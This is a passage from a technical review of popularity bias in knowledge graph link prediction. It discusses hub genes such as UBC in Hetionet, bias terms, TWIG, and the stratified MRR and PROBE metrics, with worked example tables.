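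Genes generally scored higher than other entities, so the model had learned that the answer should be a gene. Among the genes, scores rose with degree for every disease. For two diseases with few links, Fuchs endothelial dystrophy (22 links in the graph, six of them to associated genes) and fallopian tube cancer (29 links, three of them to associated genes), many high-degree genes scored higher than genes that the training set links to the disease. These are very few cases, but a model that had simply memorised its training data would have scored the linked genes higher.

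Accuracy on held-out links between diseases and genes followed the same pattern. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data.

| Degree of the correct gene | Mean rank | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 200 | 4,354 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Above 1,000 | 301 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.118 |

The model is about ten times as likely to put the right gene in its top ten if that gene is highly connected. The difference in Hits@1 is unreliable because the value for highly connected genes has an uncertainty of ±0.017. Even when the right gene is highly connected, the model ranks it outside the top ten in 88% of cases, so a preference for such genes improves the model's accuracy but leaves it low.

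The frequency prior can't fully explain these scores because degree includes links of every type. The clearest case is UBC, a gene that encodes ubiquitin, a protein that helps break down many other proteins. UBC has almost 10,000 links in Hetionet, nearly ten times as many as any other gene, but only one is to a disease, so its P(t|r) as an answer to these queries is tiny. TransE still ranks it among the top 100 entities for every disease, for example 23rd for Fuchs endothelial dystrophy and 60th for breast cancer.

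How TransE learns may explain this. Each true triple pulls a gene's vector towards a point where it would score well, and each negative pushes it away from one. With 61 negatives per true triple, drawn uniformly from all entities, each gene would appear as a negative about 2,900 times in one pass through the data (calculated from the graph's size). In the same pass, a gene with one link gets one pull, and UBC gets almost 10,000. Most of the pushes are weak because the loss gives low-scoring negatives little weight, but UBC still gets far more pulls relative to pushes. Since TransE has only one vector for each gene, pulls from links to other genes can also raise the gene's score as an answer about diseases.

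This differs from the ideal score for uniform negatives derived earlier, log P(t|h, r), where links of other types matter only if they are evidence about the answer. It also differs from Shomer and colleagues' finding that other incoming links made little difference. They measured accuracy on correct answers, using other models and a graph with a less extreme hub, so both results may be right.

Bonner and colleagues also altered the graph, which provides stronger evidence than the correlations. They chose a gene with a single link that the model had ranked last for both breast cancer and Fuchs endothelial dystrophy. After they added random links to it and retrained the model, it became one of the highest-ranked genes for both diseases. The new links were biologically meaningless, so the gene can't have risen because the model learned something true about it. Randomly rewiring UBC's links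 did not lower its rank.

In another experiment, they removed links from the gene the model ranked highest among those with no recorded association with the disease. The gene's rank fell when they removed links of all types, but changed little when they removed only its links to diseases. This again suggests that the total number of links matters more here than P(t|r).

The correlation between degree and score also appears with TransH, DistMult, RotatE and ComplEx, although it is weakest for ComplEx. It appears in two other biomedical graphs too, but is weaker in one of them, OpenBioLink. Several genes in OpenBioLink have about as many links as UBC, and UBC falls to between 232nd and 3,329th for the five diseases that Bonner and colleagues studied.

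In drug discovery, the main risk is that the model suggests the same target genes for every disease. Bonner and colleagues describe a rheumatoid arthritis project in which experts narrowed a model's top 600 genes to 55 for laboratory testing. If well-connected genes fill such a list, the experts may never see a less-studied gene that is specific to the disease. UBC would also be a poor target because interfering with it would disrupt many vital processes.

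Some genes have a high degree because they really do have many functions, and others because researchers have studied them more. Neither the graph nor a test set drawn from the same sources shows which reason applies. Bonner and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for different levels of connectivity and checking the degrees of a model's top answers. A gene that ranks highly despite having few links may be especially worth examining.

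### Measuring popularity with a separate term

The bias terms in the drug-target model of Paliwal and colleagues make it possible to measure the effect of popularity separately. The model's score has the form

f(h, r, t) = g(h, r, t) + b(h) + b(t) + c(r)

The function g depends on the positions of the entities in the vector space, while b and c are learned bias terms for entities and relations. For a tail query, b(h) and c(r) are the same for every candidate, so only g and b(t) affect the ranking.

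On a version of Hetionet with four relations, the entity biases rose with degree for all five entity types. Paliwal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 for the bias part of the score and −0.05 for the other part, g, but they are inconsistent about what these parts were correlated with. In the text they give degree, while in the figure's caption they say that the two parts are plotted against the probability of a link.

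If the text is right, the bias terms have absorbed most of the effect of degree, and g is almost free of it. If the caption is right, the probabilities depend more on popularity than on position. Only the first reading would justify the proposal to remove the effect of degree by changing the size of b(t) after training. In either case, changing the size of b(t) altered the average degree of the genes ranked first for the test diseases.

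This correction targets cases like UBC more than cases like the dollar. Because b(t) is the same under every relation, a preference for the dollar as a budget currency would have to be in g, and shrinking b(t) wouldn't remove it. A near-zero correlation between g and overall degree therefore doesn't rule out a frequency prior for particular relations.

### A network where low-degree nodes do better

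Arduini and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a network with only one relation. Its nodes are about 19,000 astrophysicists, and its 198,110 links connect those who have written a paper together. They trained node2vec, which takes random walks through a network and gives similar vectors to nodes that occur close together on those walks. They then trained a small neural network to predict from two astrophysicists' vectors whether they were linked. Accuracy was generally higher for those with few co-authors, although it rose again above a degree of about 700.

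They attribute this to node2vec starting the same number of walks from every node. Those walks can cover most of the network around an author with three co-authors, but only a small part of the network around an author with 500. Knowledge graph embedding models instead train on each triple, so entities with more triples get more training. If their explanation is right, whether common or rare entities do better depends partly on how a method divides its training among them.

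The comparison has limits. The test was to tell real links from random pairs, which is easier than ranking every entity, and with only one relation, an entity's degree is the same as its frequency under that relation. Arduini and colleagues also say that knowledge graph embeddings show the opposite trend, but they base this on the gender classifier, not on link prediction, so their paper does not directly compare the two kinds of model on the same task.

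### Predicting accuracy from graph statistics

If frequency largely determines accuracy, a model's score should be predictable from the graph's statistics. In *Extending TWIG*, Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a neural network called TWIG to predict the ranks that ComplEx gives to correct answers. Its inputs include the head and tail degrees, the relation's frequency, the tail-relation count and similar figures for neighbouring entities. It also receives the settings used to train ComplEx, such as the learning rate and the number of negatives.

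ComplEx was trained with 1,215 combinations of settings on each of five small graphs. TWIG then predicted the MRR of ComplEx for combinations that were not in TWIG's training data. R², the share of the variation in MRR that the predictions explain, ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 for graphs that TWIG had trained on and from 0.54 to 0.73 for a graph that was new to it. After TWIG had trained on 5% of the combinations for the new graph, R² rose to between 0.77 and 0.96.

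These results provide little evidence about the frequency of answers. Sardina and colleagues calculated R² separately for each graph, across different training settings. The graph's statistics don't change between those settings, so the variation that TWIG explains comes from the settings, some of which may train ComplEx very badly. For instance, the learning rates they tried range from 0.01 to 0.000001, all with 100 passes through the data. A predictor given only the settings might do nearly as well, especially on a graph it had trained on.

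The TWIG paper does not establish which statistics the model relies on. Retraining it without the tail-relation count would show whether that count improves its predictions of individual ranks. In an earlier study of nine biological graphs, described in their survey, the same researchers found that the distribution of degrees was one of the best predictors of accuracy. However, they fitted that regression to all the data, holding none back for testing, and with so few graphs some of the relationship could be due to chance.

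## Metrics that give rare answers more weight

An ordinary average counts every test query equally, so common answers influence it most. Rossi and colleagues removed queries that a common answer solves, but a metric can instead keep them and give more weight to queries with rare answers. Two such metrics exist for knowledge graphs, and both measure rarity by counting triples rather than by P(t|r).

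### Stratified MRR and Hits@K

Mohamed, Parambath and colleagues (2020), in *Popularity Agnostic Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, weight an entity or relation x by how many triples in the graph contain it:

w(x) = 1 / N(x)^β

Entities and relations have separate β values (βₑ and βᵣ), because popular entities and popular relations often don't occur together. If the top 10% of entities and relations count as popular, about 70,000 of FB15k's triples contain only popular items, 45,000 contain only unpopular ones and 477,000 contain a mixture.

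Stratified MRR takes three steps:

1. For each test triple, it averages the reciprocal ranks from the tail query and the head query, weighting each query by its answer: [w(t)/rank(t) + w(h)/rank(h)] / [w(t) + w(h)].
2. It averages the results over all test triples with the same relation.
3. It averages over the relations, weighting each by w(r).

Stratified Hits@K replaces 1/rank with 1 for an answer in the top K and 0 for any other. The stratified metrics equal the ordinary ones when βₑ = 0 and βᵣ = −1, provided each relation makes up the same share of the test set as of the graph. When both are 0, every relation counts equally, which is called macro-averaging. Mohamed and colleagues recommend plotting the score for β values from −1 to 1. The curve can show whether a model fails only on entities with almost no triples or on all but the most popular entities.

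Dividing by w(t) + w(h) in step 1 has the side effect of giving every triple of a relation the same total weight, so βₑ only moves weight between a triple's two queries. Suppose a film appears in 36 triples and the US dollar in 1,164, and a model ranks the dollar first as the film's budget currency but ranks the film 100th in the reverse query, (?, budget currency, US dollar).

| βₑ | Weight of the tail query | Weight of the head query | Score for the triple |
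| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 97% | 3% | 0.970 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.505 |
| 1 | 3% | 97% | 0.040 |

The score falls because the metric shifts weight to the head query, which is hard for any method. It would also fall for a model that predicted every film's currency correctly but could not predict which film was held out for testing.

This makes the main result of Mohamed and colleagues harder to interpret. They tested TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and HolE, a model equivalent to ComplEx, on FB15k and YAGO3-10. All four models scored lower as βₑ rose, and the researchers concluded that the models' accuracy comes from popular entities. That may be true, but the scores would fall anyway if the rarer entity in a triple is usually the one with many equally plausible rivals.

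The relation weights don't have this problem, and their results are less uniform. On FB15k, three of the models scored lower as βᵣ rose, while ComplEx did better on unpopular relations. On YAGO3-10, the scores fell and then recovered. Mohamed and colleagues suspect this is because the dataset has only 37 relations. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues found that macro-averaging by relation raised the MRR of all their models on large Freebase datasets, so common relations are not always easier to predict.

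Mohamed and colleagues also argue that stratified Hits@K is an unbiased estimate of the true Hits@K. They borrow their reasoning from recommender systems, where if a graph records only 20% of the facts about an obscure entity, each recorded fact should count as five. They assume that the chance of a fact being recorded is a power of the entity's popularity. Their evidence is that the benchmarks' frequencies are very skewed, but a complete graph could be just as skewed. The division in step 1 also undoes much of the correction, since a triple about two obscure entities counts no more than a triple about two famous entities under the same relation.

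### How PROBE scores a rank

*How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (Moon and Ko, 2026) introduced a metric called PROBE with two settings. α controls predictive sharpness, which is how quickly the score falls as the right answer moves down the list, and β controls how much more weight rare answers get. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, a longer paper from June 2026, extends the metric and tests it on more models and graphs.

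With N candidates, the score for one query is

f(rank) = 1 − (1 − rank^−α) / (1 − N^−α)

First place scores 1 and last place scores 0. At α = 1 the score is almost exactly the reciprocal rank, and as α approaches 0 it becomes 1 − log(rank)/log(N). A lower α gives more credit for near misses.

It also gives more credit to a model that knows only what type of answer a relation takes. The next table applies the formula to the invented relation from earlier, which has five possible tails among 10,000 entities, with tail A at 80% and the other four at 5% each.

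| What the predictor knows | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α close to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which five entities can be tails | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.573 | 0.881 |
| The frequency prior | 0.816 | 0.857 | 0.906 | 0.973 |
| The right tail for every head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A low α therefore makes it harder to tell whether a model has learned anything about particular heads, but it also makes missing facts distort the score less. In one example from the longer paper, ComplEx had to predict a place in Quebec, and the right answer, Rosemère, ranked 9th after filtering. Seven of the eight places above it were also in Quebec, but those facts were missing from the graph, so the fair rank was 2nd. Correcting the rank raises the reciprocal rank from 0.11 to 0.50, but it raises the score at α = 0.25 only from about 0.55 to 0.83 (calculated from the formula).

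### How PROBE weights a query

In the first version of PROBE, the weight depends on the degree of the right answer, e:

w = 1 / (ε + degree of e)^β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The longer paper replaces the degree with two terms. Entity popularity, δ(e), is the entity's degree divided by twice the number of triples in the graph. Entity-conditioned relation popularity, δ(r|e), is the share of the entity's triples that have the relation r. The weight is

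w = 1 / [(ε₁ + δ(e))^β × (ε₂ + δ(r|e))^β]

The second term accounts for entities that are popular overall but rare under a particular relation. The paper's example is Barack Obama, who appears in many triples but hardly any about sports team membership.

Without the small constants, the two terms simplify. This algebra isn't in the paper. If d(e) is the degree, d(e, r) is the number of triples that contain both e and r, and T is the number of triples in the graph, then

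δ(e) × δ(r|e) = d(e)/2T × d(e, r)/d(e) = d(e, r)/2T

The degree cancels, so the weight depends only on how many triples contain both the answer and the relation. For an entity that is only ever a tail of r, this is the tail-relation count, which Shomer and colleagues found to be the better predictor of accuracy.

The next example uses three queries whose answers have counts of 1,000, 100 and 10. The ranks given by models A, B and C come from the longer paper. The counts are invented, and the weights and scores are calculated from them with α = 1.

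| Count for the right answer | Weight, β = 0 | Weight, β = 0.8 | Rank, model A | Rank, model B | Rank, model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 33% | 2% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 33% | 13% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 33% | 84% | 300 | 10 | 5 |
| **Score, β = 0** | | | 0.501 | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| **Score, β = 0.8** | | | 0.091 | 0.140 | 0.208 |

Raising β reverses the order of the models. It also makes the score depend mostly on one query, so a weighted score is noisier than a plain average over the same test set.

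The longer paper gives two conflicting formulas for the final score. One adds up the weighted scores and divides by the number of queries, although the weights already sum to one. Under that formula, a perfect model would score 0.00002 on the 40,932 queries of FB15k-237. The other formula leaves out the division, and the published scores are consistent only with that one.

The same paper is wrong to say that stratified MRR isn't popularity-aware and that its weights depend on how the test set is grouped, not on popularity in the graph. Mohamed and colleagues calculate the weights from counts in the observed graph, and the paper's own review of earlier work describes the metric correctly. A fair but narrower criticism is that stratified MRR, unlike PROBE, can't give a triple with rare entities more weight than other triples of the same relation.

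### Which models rise and fall

The 2026 experiments cover six models and six graphs. Four of the models are RotatE, ComplEx, TuckER and pLogicNet. The other two are HousE, an embedding model that builds rotations and projections out of reflections, and RNNLogic, which learns logical rules. The table shows the scores on the three larger graphs with α = 1. RNNLogic ran out of memory on YAGO3-10.

| Model | FB15k-237, β = 0 | β = 0.8 | WN18RR, β = 0 | β = 0.8 | YAGO3-10, β = 0 | β = 0.8 |
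| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TuckER | 0.353 | 0.098 | 0.463 | 0.079 | 0.565 | 0.095 |
| pLogicNet | 0.324 | 0.110 | 0.496 | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.086 |
| RNNLogic | 0.320 | 0.086 | 0.481 | 0.082 | – | – |
| ComplEx | 0.315 | 0.082 | 0.475 | 0.103 | 0.450 | 0.079 |
| RotatE | 0.314 | 0.082 | 0.464 | 0.120 | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| HousE | 0.307 | 0.073 | 0.418 | 0.115 | 0.454 | 0.030 |

On FB15k-237, pLogicNet overtakes TuckER once β reaches 0.6, but the other four models keep their order. The changes are larger on WN18RR, where RNNLogic falls from second to fifth, RotatE rises from fourth to second and HousE rises from last to third. On YAGO3-10, however, HousE falls from third to last. No model is consistently better with rare answers across all three graphs.

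The rankings change less on the three small graphs. TuckER stays first on Family. On UMLS, HousE leads TuckER for β from 0.2 to 0.6, but TuckER is first again at 0.8. ComplEx rises from fifth to third on both Family and UMLS. On Kinship, HousE passes TuckER by 0.632 to 0.631, and TuckER's score falls by only 11%, compared with 72% on FB15k-237. Kinship's 104 entities have similar degrees, so weighting by frequency has less effect there.

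A large fall in score shows only that a model does worse when the answer has few triples with the relation. It doesn't show that the model relied on default answers. Scores on WN18RR fall by about as much as on FB15k-237, yet no test prediction in WN18RR meets Rossi and colleagues' criteria for an easy default.

At high β, the score may depend mainly on answers that never occurred with the relation in training. If PROBE counts only training triples, δ(r|e) is zero for these answers and only ε₂ limits their weight. TuckER's score of 0.098 on FB15k-237 is close to the MRR of 0.10 that Shomer and colleagues measured for TuckER on answers with a count of zero. The match could be a coincidence, since the two TuckER models were trained separately.

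A plain average can hide differences between groups of queries. Moon and Ko grouped queries by the popularity of the answer and found that RotatE had a higher MRR than RNNLogic in every group except the most popular one, but RNNLogic had the higher MRR overall. This can happen if, for example, the most popular group contains 60% of the queries and RNNLogic leads by 0.02 there but trails by 0.01 in the other groups, which gives it an overall lead of 0.008.

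How much this matters depends on the graph and the weights. In the longer paper, RotatE overtakes RNNLogic on WN18RR once β reaches 0.2, but RNNLogic leads on FB15k-237 at β = 0.8. In the first paper, which weights by degree, RotatE leads on FB15k-237 at the same β, by 0.177 to 0.170.

The two papers also report different ranks for pLogicNet on WN18RR. It drops from second to fourth place in the first paper but stays in first place throughout in the second. The weights may not be the only cause, because pLogicNet's unweighted score also differs, at 0.474 and 0.496. In the longer paper, the training checkpoint is chosen using the same metric that is reported. The scores at β = 0 and β = 0.8 may therefore come from different versions of a model, which could explain part of any change in rank.

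### Counts and the frequency prior

The tail-relation count equals P(t|r) multiplied by the number of triples the relation has, so within one relation, weighting by the count is the same as weighting by the prior, apart from a constant factor. Across relations, the two weightings can differ completely. The table compares them at β = 0.8, ignoring the small constants and giving the first row a weight of 1 in both columns. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from published results.

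| Right answer | P(t given r) | Weight by count | Weight by prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only tail of a relation with 10 triples | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| The dollar, with 1,164 of 1,210 film budgets | 96.2% | 0.02 | 1.03 |
| A tail with 100 of a relation's 5,000 triples | 2% | 0.16 | 22.9 |
| A tail with 10 of a relation's 5,000 triples | 0.2% | 1 | 144 |

Weighting by count gives the first and last rows equal weight, although a frequency baseline answers the first perfectly and would nearly always fail on the last. It also gives the first row about six times the weight of the third, where the prior is little help. A model could therefore score higher under PROBE by learning the default answers of many small relations. Multiplying each weight by the relation's size to the power β would fix this, because the weight would then depend on the prior instead of the count.

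Weighting by the prior can give some trivial queries a high weight. In the relation between travel destinations and months, each month has a prior of 1/12 and would get about seven times the weight of a relation's only tail. Filtering makes both kinds of query trivial, so relations with a fixed set of answers would need separate treatment.

The small constants also affect the weights. An average entity in FB15k-237 has a δ(e) of about 0.00007. If ε₁ were 0.001, the entity term would give an entity with one triple about 5% more weight than an average one, instead of 18 times as much.

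The longer paper defines the weight by the missing entity, but illustrates relation popularity with queries such as (Brunei, organization, ?), where the relation makes up 91% of the given entity's triples. Weights calculated from the given entity would reflect how many organisations the graph lists for Brunei and would not directly depend on how common the answer is.

### When to use the weights

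The right average depends on what the model is for. For filling in the currencies of films like those in the test set, the plain average roughly predicts the error rate. Someone looking for genes linked to a rare disease gains little from another well-known gene, so a score that gives rare answers more weight suits them better.

The choice of weighting can change which predictor scores better. Suppose a metric gives each of the five tails in the invented relation the same total weight, as β = 1 does within a single relation. The predictors are those from the discussion of bias-prone queries, where a clue about each head is right either 70% or 90% of the time.

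| Predictor | Hits@1, plain | Hits@1, equal weight for each tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prior alone | 80% | 20% |
| The 70% clue and the prior | 80% | 20% |
| The 70% clue alone | 70% | 70% |
| The 90% clue and the prior | 90% | 90% |

The third predictor answers ten fewer ordinary queries correctly in every hundred because it ignores the prior, yet it scores far better than the second under equal weights. It would be the better choice only for a user who values a rare answer much more than a common one.

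Moon and Ko recommend an α above 1 for applications such as medical graphs and a β above 0.4 when rare entities matter. They base these values on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, neither of which is a medical graph, so the values are rough starting points. *PROBE-Web* (2026) presents an interactive tool that compares models across many settings, so users don't have to commit to one.

Neither average shows how a model reached its answers. The first two predictors in the table have the same Hits@1 under both averages, although one ignores the head and the other uses it. Their MRRs differ by 0.03, and equal weights widen that gap to 0.11. For this relation, a Hits@1 above 20% under equal weights would show that a predictor uses the head, because no fixed answer can exceed 20%. This doesn't hold for a score pooled over many relations, because a fixed answer is always right for a relation with only one tail.
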